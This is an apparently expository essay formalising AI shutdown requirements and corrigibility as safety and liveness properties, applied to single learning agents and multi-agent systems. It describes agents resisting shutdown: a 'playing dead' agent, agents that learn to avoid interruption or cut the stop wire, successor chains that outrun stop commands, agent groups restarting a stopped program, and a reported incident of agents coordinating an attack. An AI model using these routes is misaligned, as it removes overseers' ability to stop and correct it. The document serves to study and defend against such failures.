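Developers test an agent in one setting and deploy it in another. The main result of Gunter and colleagues states when an agent that shuts down in the first setting will also shut down in the second. It needs a measure of how similar two settings are, and they use one called the bisimulation metric. The distance between two states s and t is

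d(s, t) = maxₐ { c_R |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c_T W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) }

where a ranges over actions, R is the reward, P gives the probabilities of the next state, and the weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. W is the smallest amount of work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability between states, where moving it further costs more. Since W itself uses d to measure how far apart states are, the definition is recursive: two states are close if each action earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close. Two decision processes are within δ of each other if every state of either one has a counterpart in the other at a distance below δ.

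**Stability theorem.** Suppose a decision process M is (N, ε)-safe. Then there is a δ between 0 and 1 such that any process M′ within δ of M is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that every shutdown state of M′ is more than √δ away from every other state of M′.

For policies within half the original margin of the optimum, a small enough change of setting therefore adds at most one step to the average time before shutdown. Requiring an even smaller change can make both the added time and the reduction in the margin arbitrarily small.

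The condition on the shutdown states excludes a behavior the paper calls "playing dead". The example starts with a process that has one shutdown state and adds a second state that closely resembles it. In the new state the agent does nothing, except that one action gives it a tiny chance of returning to a state where it can earn rewards. Every transition that led to shutdown is then redirected to the lookalike. The original and altered processes are very close in the metric, but no near-optimal policy ever shuts down in the altered one. If the chance of returning is one in a thousand per step, the agent appears halted to an observer for a thousand steps on average, then resumes earning rewards. No prefix of the run violates "a halted agent stays halted" until the agent restarts.

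A second theorem drops the assumption that the agent is near-optimal and treats a fixed policy, such as a trained language model. The states are now the vectors by which the network represents its input, and the quantity of interest is the probability p that the agent eventually reaches S_safe. A tiny change of setting can raise p suddenly, since a minute chance of shutdown at every step is enough to raise it from 0 to 1. But it can lower p only gradually. For small enough changes, p falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

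B = 1/(1 − λ) · (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) · |S_safe|

where |S_safe| is the number of shutdown states. The number λ measures how long the agent tends to linger among the other states from which it can still reach shutdown, and it approaches 1 for an agent that lingers very long. With a single shutdown state, λ = 0.9 gives B = 110, and λ = 0.99 gives B = 10,100. The guarantee is thus much weaker for agents that take a long time to shut down.

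Gunter and colleagues concede that the changes their theorems allow may be too small to matter in practice. They also expect the second guarantee to weaken as models become more capable. A more capable model can better distinguish a test from real use, so its internal representations of the two will lie further apart.

### Learning despite interruptions

A learning agent might come to resist shutdown even if nobody designed it to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to prefer the work outside. In other circumstances it might learn to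 disable its shutdown button.

Their first step is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior instead of an event in its environment. Let h be the history so far and π the policy that the agent follows when left alone, its base policy. The agent then takes action a with probability

θₜ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h)

Here I(h) indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, for example because an operator has sent a signal. π_INT is the policy that the agent follows during an interruption, such as stopping all motion, and θₜ is the probability that an interruption called for at step t takes effect at that step. This probability has to start below 1 and approach 1 over time. It can't start at 1 because an agent that always stopped in certain places would never learn what lies beyond them. On one schedule that the paper allows, θₜ = 1 −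 1/log t, a signal sent at step one million would still have about a 7% chance of not taking effect at that step. So during training, the agent is not guaranteed to stop by a deadline, even a generous one.

The definition of safe interruptibility compares two values after each history hₜ, which includes all the interruptions so far. V\*(hₜ) is the value of the best possible policy from that point on, and V^π(hₜ) is the value of the agent's base policy, both calculated as if no more interruptions would come. The base policy is safely interruptible if

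V\*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1

for every rule I and every interruption policy, given a suitable schedule for θₜ. A weaker version requires only that the average of the gaps up to time t approach zero. In either version, the agent should eventually act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. It then has no learned reason to avoid interruptions, or to seek them.

An agent that takes interruptions into account and maximizes its reward can fail this test. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, γ = 0.5 and the agent starts in state s₁, where it has two choices:

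- action *b* pays 0.9 and leaves it in s₁;
- action *a* pays 1 and takes it to s₂, where *a* pays 1 again, but where an interruption forces it to take *b*, which pays 0.

Without interruptions, always choosing *a* is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, that policy is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. Always choosing *b* is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An agent that maximizes reward under interruptions therefore stays in s₁, where nobody can interrupt it, and the gap stays at 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 forever.

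### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms that differ in a single term. Both keep a table Q(s, a) of estimates of how much reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, both move the entry for that step toward a target, which is the reward r just received plus γ times an estimate for the next state s′:

| Algorithm | Target |
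|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ · (the highest value of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′) |
| Sarsa | r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next |

Suppose the agent moves from s₁ to s₂ and an interruption forces it to take *b*. Q-learning still updates its estimate for *a* in s₁ with the value of the best action in s₂, as if the agent had been free to choose. Its estimates in s₁ converge to 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for *a* and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for *b*, so it learns to choose *a*. Sarsa instead uses the value of the forced action. As θₜ approaches 1, its estimate for *a* falls to at most 1 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 × 2) = 1.5, below the 1.8 for *b*, so Sarsa learns to stay where nobody can interrupt it.

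Q-learning is "off-policy" because it can learn the value of the best policy while following a different one. Sarsa is "on-policy" because it learns the value of the policy it follows, including any interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by drawing a′ from the base policy instead of using the action the agent was forced to take. They also prove the weaker version of safe interruptibility for an idealized agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment but can't run on a real computer. They leave open whether all learning algorithms can be fixed in such a way.

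The proofs for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa assume that the agent can get from every state to every other state. This assumption excludes permanent shutdowns and wires that nobody can mend once the agent has cut them. The results therefore apply to pauses, but not to the permanent shutdown states of Gunter and colleagues. Safe interruptibility also doesn't forbid any action, so if the best way to do the task involves cutting the wire, a safely interruptible agent will learn to cut it.

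### Why no finite history refutes convergence

Suppose an observer could read off the gap gₜ = V\*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) at each step. The gap converges to zero exactly when, for every tolerance k > 0, the formula F G (g < k) is true, meaning that the gap stays below k from some point on. Manolios and Trefler classify a property of the same form, "a occurs only finitely often", as a liveness property, because any prefix can continue without another a. Convergence is a liveness property of the sequence of gaps for the same reason. After any prefix, the gap could be zero at every later step, and this one continuation satisfies the formula for every k.

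A Sarsa agent that has stayed in s₁ for a million steps, with a gap of 0.2 throughout, has not yet violated the requirement, because it might still start choosing *a* later. The proof that Sarsa fails relies on knowledge of the algorithm rather than observations of its behavior. Nor can we confirm convergence from a log, because a gap that has shrunk to almost nothing could grow again.

As with halting, adding a deadline would produce a safety property of the sequence of gaps, such as "the gap is below 0.1 at every step after the millionth". But the theorems cover only the limit and give no bound on how soon an agent gets close to it. In practice the observer cannot calculate the gap anyway, since calculating V\* requires full knowledge of the environment. Because the definition includes the condition "with probability 1", it is strictly a requirement on the probabilities of runs, like that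 of Gunter and colleagues.

### Three agents that pass for the wrong reason

A designer might require both that the agent never interfere with shutdown and that it eventually halt. Each requirement rules out a failure that the other allows, as two badly behaved versions of the toy agent show. The two requirements together do not ensure that the agent is useful, since a third version meets both and is useless.

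| Agent | Its run | G ¬*interfering* | G(*commanded* ⇒ F *halted*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the command | *working, commanded, commanded, …* | satisfied | violated |
| Cuts the wire in advance | *working, interfering, working, working, …* | violated | satisfied |
| Halts at once, unasked | *halted, halted, halted, …* | satisfied | satisfied |

The agent that ignores the command satisfies the ban because it carries on with its task without doing anything to the button. The agent that cuts the wire satisfies both eventual and bounded halting vacuously, because its run contains no *commanded* step to respond to.

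Vacuous results are a common problem in hardware design. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) uses the standard example of a requirement that every request be followed by an acknowledgment, which any system satisfies if it never receives a request. The paper cites researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and that vacuous passes always indicated a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

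If the suspect part of a formula occurs only once, a verifier can test whether that part affects the result by replacing it with "false" and checking the formula again. Eventual halting becomes G(*commanded* ⇒ false), which is equivalent to G ¬*commanded*. If the verifier can prove this too, no command ever arrives in the model, so the original result doesn't show how the system responds to one. In IBM's hardware, a badly modeled environment might cause this kind of empty result, whereas the agent that cuts the wire causes it itself.

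Tests of language models can have the same gap. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) insert a stop request into the record of a task in progress and see how a model responds. They point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would score as fully compliant. Such manipulation is a separate problem because an agent can do it without touching the shutdown button.

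Gunter and colleagues mention a design by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter in which every state has a negative reward except death, which has a reward of zero, so the agent tries to shut down as soon as it can. Gunter and colleagues call such an agent fairly safe but not very useful. It easily passes their test, but it would usually fail safe interruptibility, which compares the agent with the best possible policy for its task.

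A designer can exclude this agent by adding F(*done* ∨ *commanded*), which requires that at some time the agent finish its task or receive a stop command. Combined with "a halted agent stays halted", this implicitly forbids the agent from halting before either has happened. The designer wants this restriction, unlike the ban on early shutdown that resulted from simply requiring the agent to finish its task.

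An agent could still satisfy the new requirement by getting someone to press the button. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on the shutdown problem, includes in his definition a ban on causing the button press. Thorstad leaves this ban out because he does not assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

### Whether the system can still be stopped

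What is wrong with the agent that cuts the wire is that, from then on, nobody *can* stop it. Linear temporal logic has no word for "can", since each of its formulas describes a single run. Computation tree logic adds two quantifiers over the possible continuations of a state: A for "on every path from here" and E for "on at least one path from here". The requirement that the system can still be stopped becomes

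AG EF *halted*

In words: at every state the system can reach, there is some continuation that leads to *halted*.

The requirement that an agent can always still halt is not a trace property, and neither is the EU AI Act's stop-button clause when read as a duty to keep a halt available. Even the full set of a system's visible runs does not determine whether the system meets the requirement. Consider two agents whose logs record only whether they are *working* or *halted*. The first decides at each step whether to go on. The second decides in secret, before its first step, either when it will halt or that it never will. Both can produce exactly the same logs: any number of *working* steps followed by *halted*, or *working* forever. But only the first agent can always still halt, because the second cannot if it has decided never to.

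Manolios and Trefler therefore treat requirements of this kind as sets of trees instead of sets of runs. A tree contains all the possible futures of a system and branches wherever more than one next state is possible. Tree properties have their own safety and liveness classes. A property is in one of these classes, "universally live", if every tree cut off at a finite depth can be extended to satisfy it. AG EF *halted* is universally live because one can always add a halt below every cut. If an analyst explores all of an agent's possible futures up to some depth and finds no halt, this does not refute the requirement unless the analyst also knows something about what lies deeper.

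A complete model with finitely many states provides that knowledge. Take an agent whose wire nobody can repair, and add a state *severed*, in which it works on with the wire cut. Its possible steps are:

- from *working* to *working*, *commanded* or *interfering*;
- from *commanded* to *halted*;
- from *interfering* to *severed*;
- from *severed* to *severed*, and from *halted* to *halted*.

The verifier finds the states from which the agent can still halt by working backward:

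1. Start with the set Y = {*halted*}.
2. Add every state that has a step into Y. This adds *commanded*.
3. Repeat. This adds *working*.
4. Stop when a round adds nothing. Here the fourth state of interest, *interfering*, leads only to *severed*, which leads only to itself, so Y is complete.

The procedure always ends because the number of states is finite. AG EF *halted* is then true exactly if the system never leaves Y. Gurfinkel and Chechik allow a set of states to serve as a proposition in a formula, so this condition can be written as G Y. In this model, G Y is equivalent to G ¬*interfering*, because *severed* can only follow *interfering*. This turns a statement about possible futures into an invariant, and the designer can derive the list of forbidden acts from the model instead of having to write it. The agent above violates the invariant because it has a step from *working* to *interfering*.

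The reduction holds only for the model used to compute Y. If a technician can repair the wire, *severed* also has a step to *working*. All five states then belong to Y, and the system satisfies AG EF *halted* even if the agent cuts the wire after every repair. If the agent keeps learning, its possible steps change and the verifier must recompute Y.

The same procedure covers the definition of Gunter and colleagues when the policy is fixed and the model is finite. If the agent can reach a halt from every state, then there is a number n and a probability p > 0 such that, from any state, it halts within n steps with probability at least p. The chance that it is still running after k·n steps is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows, so it halts with probability 1. Conversely, if the agent can enter a state from which no halt is possible, it has some chance of never halting. "Ends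 up shut down with probability 1" and "can always still halt" are therefore equivalent in such a model.

The equivalence also shows how weak AG EF *halted* is. E requires only that some path exist, however improbable and regardless of whose choices produce it. If the model includes every action the agent could take, a path on which the agent chooses to halt is enough. An overseer wants the power to bring about a halt whatever the agent does. Alternating-time temporal logic, an extension of computation tree logic, can express this, and in a known finite model the requirement again reduces to staying inside a computable set of states. The backward search then adds a state only if the overseer can force the system from that state into the set.

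### What a test transcript can refute

In recent tests of language models, including those by Biyani and colleagues, models usually stopped when told to, but the rate of non-compliance varied widely between models and situations. No model complied in every scenario. Thorstad cautions against drawing broad conclusions about future systems from such experiments.

A test produces a finite transcript, so it can refute only requirements that a finite transcript can violate. In the two benchmark settings that Biyani and colleagues use, a model gets one reply to the stop request, or two if it first asks to verify the sender's signature. A model that carries on with its task violates "stop within this reply", which is bounded halting with a very short deadline. The transcript doesn't show a violation of eventual halting, because the model might have stopped after the test ended. It also doesn't show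 that the system could not have been stopped, because it records only one path, and AG EF *halted* depends on whether other paths lead to a halt.

A model that stops has satisfied the requirement only in that trial. Biyani and colleagues note that a model's reply that it is stopping does not prove that the process stays shut down. Their main experiment has 63,000 trials, but even a model that had complied in all of its trials could have refused the next request.

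## Halting a system made of many agents

Stopping one agent may leave others running. Developers now build systems in which an agent splits a task among other agents, which can delegate further or start new agents. Such a system has halted when none of its agents is running. Every agent can meet its own deadline while the system runs forever, because agents can keep starting new ones before they stop. An overseer therefore also needs requirements on the whole system, and the most important is a limit on starting new agents.

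### Thirty properties for an orchestrating agent

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) states 30 requirements for such systems in temporal logic. In one example, a user asks a financial planner to "create a budget and invest $1,000". One agent gathers market data, another calculates the risk, and a third makes the investment.

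Sixteen of the requirements concern the host agent, which deals with the user. It works out what the user wants, looks up suitable agents and tools in a registry, and draws up a plan showing which sub-tasks must wait for others. It then sends out the sub-tasks and combines the results into a reply. The other fourteen requirements concern the life of a single sub-task, which has eleven possible states. A successful sub-task passes from CREATED through READY, DISPATCHING and IN PROGRESS to COMPLETED. One that fails may be retried or passed to a substitute agent, and it ends in ERROR if nothing works. The user or an outside agent can also set a sub-task to CANCELED at various points.

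The table gives one formula for each label that Allegrini and colleagues use, with shortened names. A means "on every path" and E means "on at least one path".

| Their label | Number | Example | Class by the formal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness | 12 | AG(*request* ⇒ AF *reply*) | liveness |
| Completeness | 1 | AG(*request* ⇒ AF(*plan* ∨ *clarify*)) | liveness |
| Fairness | 2 | AG(*call* ⇒ AF *answer*) | liveness |
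| Safety | 10 | AG(*canceled* ⇒ AX *canceled*) | safety |
| Transition constraints | 3 | AG((*retry scheduled* ∧ *retry permitted*) ⇒ AX *dispatching*) | safety |
| Reachability | 2 | EF *reply* | neither |

The formal tests apply to trace properties, which 28 of the 30 formulas express. For instance, a system satisfies AG(p ⇒ AF q) exactly if all its runs satisfy G(p ⇒ F q), the form of eventual halting. The other two are reachability formulas, which concern what is possible, so the tests do not apply to them. One of these, EF *reply*, means only that a reply is possible from the start. This is weaker than its description, which says that the host can "always" reach a state in which it replies. That would be AG EF *reply*, the form used earlier for a system that people can always still stop.

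The fairness formulas have the same form as most of the liveness formulas, but computer scientists usually call a property "fairness" when a proof assumes it rather than establishing it. The host cannot make an outside agent answer a call, so a proof about the host has to assume that the answer comes. Allegrini and colleagues describe fairness as an assumption, although they list it among the properties to verify. They also allow a call to time out. The host then no longer depends on the outside agent, because it can treat silence as a failure after a fixed time.

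### Cancelling a task

In the framework, CANCELED is one of three permitted end states, and a canceled sub-task stays canceled. But none of the 30 properties requires a cancellation request to have any effect, so a system that ignores the request and finishes the job satisfies them all.

Some of the properties conflict with cancellation. One requires every sub-task in DISPATCHING to reach IN PROGRESS eventually, but a sub-task that the user cancels in DISPATCHING never can, because cancellation is permanent. Two other properties conflict when the user cancels a sub-task that another depends on. The host must eventually start every sub-task in its plan, but it may not start one until those it depends on are complete. If the user of the financial planner cancels the risk calculation, the host must either start the investment without it or never start the investment, and either choice breaks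 a rule. Together, the rules forbid the user from cancelling at such moments, although no single rule does.

Allegrini and colleagues leave the checking of actual systems to future work. A check that included a user who cancels would expose these clashes. To remove them, a designer could weaken each conflicting liveness property so that cancellation also satisfies it. The rule for DISPATCHING, for example, would become

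AG(*dispatching* ⇒ AF(*in progress* ∨ *canceled*))

The designer would then add that every sub-task ends within d steps of a request to cancel, which is bounded halting for a sub-task.

### Three agents that each halt on time

Even a deadline for every agent does not guarantee that the system halts. Suppose a system has three agents, A₁, B₁ and C₁, and the overseer gives all three a stop command at step 0. Each agent halts within 2 steps of receiving the command, but it may first start one successor. The successor receives the command as soon as it starts, and it behaves in the same way. If every agent starts its successor one step after receiving the command and halts one step later, the system develops like this:

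| Step | Agents running | Halted so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A₁, B₁, C₁ | 0 |
| 1 | A₁, B₁, C₁, A₂, B₂, C₂ | 0 |
| 2 | A₂, B₂, C₂, A₃, B₃, C₃ | 3 |
| 3 | A₃, B₃, C₃, A₄, B₄, C₄ | 6 |

By step 100, 297 agents have halted, all on time, and six are still running. The system never halts, although a tester who examined any single agent would find that it met its deadline.

The trick depends on giving each successor a new two-step deadline. If a single deadline ran from the overseer's original command, the system would violate it at step 2, when six agents are still running. That single deadline is a requirement on the whole system, and nobody can check it by timing one agent from when it receives the command.

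A system can undo a halt without any agent having a motive to do so. Kubernetes, a common program for managing software on many machines, restarts any software that should be running according to its settings, so it undoes a halt that leaves those settings unchanged. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) includes this pattern in its model of infrastructure run by agents.

### No new agents after the command

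The repair is to forbid agents from starting others once the overseer has given the command:

G(*commanded* ⇒ (¬*start* W *released*))

Here *start* means that one agent starts another, and *released* means that an authorized person has lifted the stop. This is a safety property because a run violates it at the step where the forbidden start occurs.

With this rule, counting the running agents is enough to prove that the system halts. After the command, no step can raise the number of running agents, n, and each agent that halts lowers it by one. In the example, all three agents halt by step 2, so n is then zero. If the agents only had to halt eventually, with no deadline, n would still reach zero because each remaining agent must halt at some time and no new agent can replace it. Like the counter of remaining task steps in the earlier liveness proof, n is a variant function. Without the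 rule, the proof fails because each group of three that halts is replaced by another three.

A complete ban on starting new agents may be too strict if an agent needs help to stop safely, for instance to close open trades. The designer can instead give each agent an allowance g. An agent with g above zero may start one successor, which receives an allowance of g − 1, and the parent's allowance then drops to zero. To prove that this system halts, let each running agent count for 2g + 1 and let V be the total.

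- When an agent starts a successor, its own value falls from 2g + 1 to 1, and the successor adds 2(g − 1) + 1. The new total for the pair is 2g, so V falls by one.
- When an agent halts, V falls by at least one.

Three agents, each with an allowance of 1, have V = 9. They can start three successors, and all six agents then have to halt, which makes nine events.

Limiting the number of agents also makes the system verifiable. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) considers agents with limits on their memory and on the running time of their tools. If each agent has at most N possible states, a system of n agents has at most Nⁿ joint states. A verifier can simulate the system until it stops or a joint state repeats, after which the system can do nothing new. The simulation can still take very long, since ten agents with 100 states each have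 10²⁰ joint states. If the number of agents can grow without limit, no procedure can verify every system.

### A deadline along a chain of delegation

In the example, all three agents received the command at once. In practice, the overseer may be able to reach only the host agent, which must pass the command to the agents it started, and so on down the chain. Suppose the command takes at most e steps to pass from one agent to the next, each agent halts within d steps of receiving it, and the last agent is k hops from the first.

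1. The first agent receives the command at step 0.
2. If an agent i hops away has the command by step ie, the next agent has it by step (i + 1)e.
3. So an agent i hops away has the command by step ie and halts by step ie + d.
4. This is latest for i = k, so the whole system halts by step **ke + d**.

With three hops, two steps per hop and five steps for each agent to halt, the system deadline is 3 × 2 + 5 = 11 steps. The halting time d is added only once because the agents halt largely in parallel. If the agents form a tree, the number of hops k is the length of its longest branch.

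The calculation assumes that a parent may halt as soon as it has passed on the command, which can leave its children without supervision. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) presents a formal model in which every agent but the first has one parent, and by default only that parent or the main agent at the top may terminate it. If both have halted, no agent has the authority to terminate a child that ignores the command.

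A more careful design makes each parent wait until its children confirm that they have halted. The last agent still halts by step ke + d. Each of the k agents above it then waits up to e steps for the confirmation and takes up to d steps to halt, so the deadline becomes

ke + d + k(e + d) = 2ke + (k + 1)d

In the example this is 32 steps instead of 11. The parent's own deadline must now run from the last confirmation it receives, because its children may need longer than d steps.

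Both deadlines also assume that k stays fixed. An agent that has not yet received the command can still start others, so the chain may grow faster than the command travels. If whichever agent is last in the chain starts a new one at every step, and the command takes two steps per hop, the system never halts, even though every agent that receives the command obeys it. After 100 steps, the command has covered 50 hops, while a chain that began with three hops has 103.

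The ban on new agents therefore has to take effect everywhere when the overseer gives the command, whether or not each agent has received it. The ordinary software that creates the agents should enforce the ban. Perez explains that a model's output has no effect until a program carries it out, and that operators can stop that program by conventional means, such as revoking its passwords, whatever the model produces.

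Agents that take a stop command from other agents also need to know that it is genuine. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had changed his display name to the owner's. Cai and colleagues analyze a case in which a newly created agent could terminate a sibling, which their model forbids.

### Assuming that messages arrive

A delay of at most e per hop is a strong assumption about the network. Eventual halting needs less, but it does need the command to arrive at some time:

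G(*sent* ⇒ F *delivered*)

Assuming that the network eventually delivers the stop command to every agent is a fairness assumption, like assuming that a process keeps taking steps. If the network never delivers the command to one agent, that agent keeps working and vacuously satisfies "halt after receiving a stop command", but the system as a whole violates eventual halting.

Real networks lose messages, so even this assumption is too strong. A weaker one is that a command the overseer sends infinitely often arrives infinitely often (G F *sent* ⇒ G F *delivered*). A command sent once may be lost, so the overseer has to repeat it until every agent confirms. Under this weaker assumption, repetition is enough for eventual halting but not for halting by a deadline, since any number of attempts may fail before one succeeds.

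The designer can avoid having to deliver a stop command by letting each agent work only while it holds a permission that expires r steps after the overseer issues it. The overseer keeps issuing new permissions while the system should run. When the overseer stops, every agent halts within r + d steps of the last permission. This works even if the network fails completely, provided that the agents cannot tamper with the clock or extend their own permissions. However, a network failure also halts agents that nobody wanted to stop. Sahoo and Shenk find the same trade-off in their model. A stop survives a network failure only if the software blocks every restart it cannot confirm, which also delays legitimate restarts.

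### Successors that obey

A rule about starting agents after the stop command does not cover agents that started earlier, which must also obey the command. The best-known definition of corrigibility, from 2015, includes a clause on successors for this reason. The requirement that "every agent that ever starts halts within d steps of receiving a stop command" is a safety property of the system's runs, because one agent that fails to halt in time violates it permanently.

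It is much harder for a parent to verify in advance that a new agent will obey. Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can determine, for every agent with unlimited computing resources, whether it will run a given dangerous program or an equivalent one. For the same reason, a parent cannot determine whether an arbitrary new program will always obey. But a platform can refuse to start any program that is not on a list its developers have already verified. "Every running agent runs a listed program" is then an invariant. Even with such a list, the ban on starting agents after the command is still necessary, because every successor in the example with three agents obeys.

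A successor also has to know that a stop is in force. In the model of Cai and colleagues, a new agent may inherit all, part or none of its parent's memory. An agent that inherits none starts work without knowing about an earlier stop command. One that copied its parent's memory before the command may keep using the outdated copy, a problem Cai and colleagues list among the weaknesses of current systems. The platform should therefore give every new agent the current status of the stop separately from its parent's memory.

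The stop must also apply to the successor. In Sahoo and Shenk's model, a stop that names one program does not cover a successor with a new identity, and a stop meant to cover all descendants misses any whose origin nobody recorded. They examine a remedy in which the system refuses to run programs without a record of their origin, but this also blocks legitimate programs that lack one.

Other researchers try to give agents an incentive to create obedient successors, rather than use a list of verified programs to restrict what agents can start. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to turn a goal into one under which an agent accepts updates, and extends this to all of that agent's descendants. It proves that, under a stated condition, the change does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also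 claims guarantees that cover self-replication.

### Why tests of single agents are not enough

Franco and Gershenson prove that testing agents in isolation cannot establish that a system of them is safe. For example, for each number k, there could be a sender αₖ that sends the message k and stops, and a receiver βₖ that does something forbidden if it receives k and otherwise stops. Each agent is harmless alone, because the sender does nothing forbidden and the receiver gets no message. But when α₁ and β₁ run together, β₁ receives the message 1 and does something forbidden.

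They then prove that no list of approved agents can be exactly right, meaning that a pair is safe if and only if both members are on the list. The pair α₁ and β₂ is safe, and so is the pair α₂ and β₁, so all four agents would have to be on the list. But α₁ and β₁ are not safe together. A cautious list is still possible. A certifier could approve only agents that never do anything forbidden, no matter what messages they receive, but it would then reject β₁ even for systems without α₁.

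Sahoo and Shenk apply a similar idea to shutdown. In their model, a government has lawfully stopped a program on infrastructure managed by five agents. From the normal starting state, no agent can restart the program alone, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents can. One agent can write something in shared records that satisfies the condition under which another may restart the program. Each agent stays within its permissions. "The stopped program does not run again" is a safety property, as Sahoo and Shenk note, so a log of the whole system would show the violation.

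Testing the agents one at a time can still find this weakness if the tester also tries starting states that the other agents could have created, but it is hard to know which states those are. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that the lasting remedy is to restrict restarting itself. They also conclude that operators who withdraw an agent's permission to restart must do so no later than the halt, or the agent may restart the program before losing permission. They worked out their results by hand for an architecture they designed, with agents that follow fixed rules, so the figure of 10 in 31 does not measure how common such failures are.

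A system that passes a test as a whole may also fail later because its agents learn. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, imagine a delivery company whose supervisor can close a region by withholding new routes to it. Over time, some agents save old routes for reuse and others learn to repair broken connections. When the supervisor next closes a region, deliveries continue on the saved routes, although no agent has exceeded its role and the problem was not visible in routine performance. If the supervisor cuts a connection to stop the deliveries, a repair agent treats the cut as a fault to fix. Han and Boyle therefore propose documenting, for every update to such a system, which of the supervisor's controls it affects. Their hypothetical example shows why a proof that a system halts no longer holds when its agents acquire new ways to act.

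Some experimental evidence suggests that teams of agents behave worse than single agents. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared the two on 12 tasks for a simulated consultancy and a software team. The teams met more of the business goals but behaved less ethically. Agents working on one narrow part of a task overlooked constraints on the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. The experiments did not test shutdown, but a stop command is also a constraint that has to hold when a task is divided among agents.

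Agents tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more monitors. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of a three-agent system in which joint errors were 3.53 times as frequent as they would have been if the agents erred independently. Suppose two monitors each miss one violation in ten. They would both miss one in 100 if their errors were independent, but about one in 28 if joint errors were 3.53 times as frequent. Correlation matters less for the requirement that every agent halt. If each of three agents ignores a stop command 1% of the time, the chance that at least one does so is at most 3%, however their errors are related.

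In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test set up a message board, and 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Franco and Gershenson compare them to the receiver βₖ, which does nothing dangerous until the right message arrives. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could not have sent the agents a stop command, because it did not know whose they were.

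## The 2015 definition of corrigibility, item by item

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "corrigible" to AI research and defined it in two ways, as four requirements on an agent's conduct and as five conditions on its utility function, the formula that the agent tries to maximize. Most of the conduct requirements are safety or liveness properties once stated precisely. The conditions on the utility function aren't, because they concern what the agent has an incentive to do, and a run shows only what it did.

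### Four requirements on conduct

In the informal definition, a corrigible agent

1. tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers;
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

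Tolerating shutdown requires the agent to halt after a command, which is a liveness property unless there is a deadline, and not to interfere, which is a safety property if the forbidden acts are listed. "Preferably assists" is not a trace property, because it forbids nothing and only ranks some permitted runs above others. A trace property separates allowed runs from forbidden ones without ranking them.

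A ban on a list of deceptive acts would also be a safety property. But whether an act manipulates someone usually depends on more than the act itself, so non-manipulation needs separate treatment.

The repair requirement has the same form as eventual halting:

G(*broken* ⇒ F(*repaired* ∨ *reported*))

It is therefore a liveness property, and adding a deadline (replacing F with F≤d) turns it into a safety property. Since a report usually takes less time than a repair, a designer could require a report within one step and a repair within a hundred steps. The word "tends" makes the original requirement even weaker. An agent that reports nine faults in ten arguably has the tendency, so one missed report doesn't show that the agent lacks it.

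Repair can also conflict with halting. Suppose the button breaks and the overseer immediately sends a stop command by another route. If the agent halts at once and stays halted, it never repairs the button or reports the fault, so it violates the repair requirement. To meet both requirements, it must do one or the other before halting, and it could use the broken button as a reason to keep running. Allowing *halted* as a third way to satisfy the repair requirement removes the conflict.

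The requirement to preserve the programmers' ability to shut the agent down is about what people can do. Like AG EF *halted*, it is not a trace property, though it reduces to an invariant in a known finite model. The part about new agents requires every successor to obey too.

### Five conditions on a utility function

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. Soares and colleagues start with two such functions. U_N is the programmers' first, possibly mistaken, attempt to describe the agent's normal task, and U_S rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a single function U that meets five conditions. The table pairs each condition with the closest requirement on runs.

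| Condition on U | Closest requirement on runs | Class of that requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. U must incentivize shutdown after a press | The agent halts after a press | Liveness, or safety with a deadline |
| 2. U must not incentivize preventing a press | The agent never blocks the button | Safety, for listed acts |
| 3. U must not incentivize causing a press | The agent never presses the button or gets someone else to | Safety, for listed acts |
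| 4. U must incentivize creating new agents only if they obey shutdown commands | Every new agent halts after a press | Liveness, or safety with a deadline |
| 5. Otherwise, the agent should maximize U_N | The agent finishes its task | Liveness |

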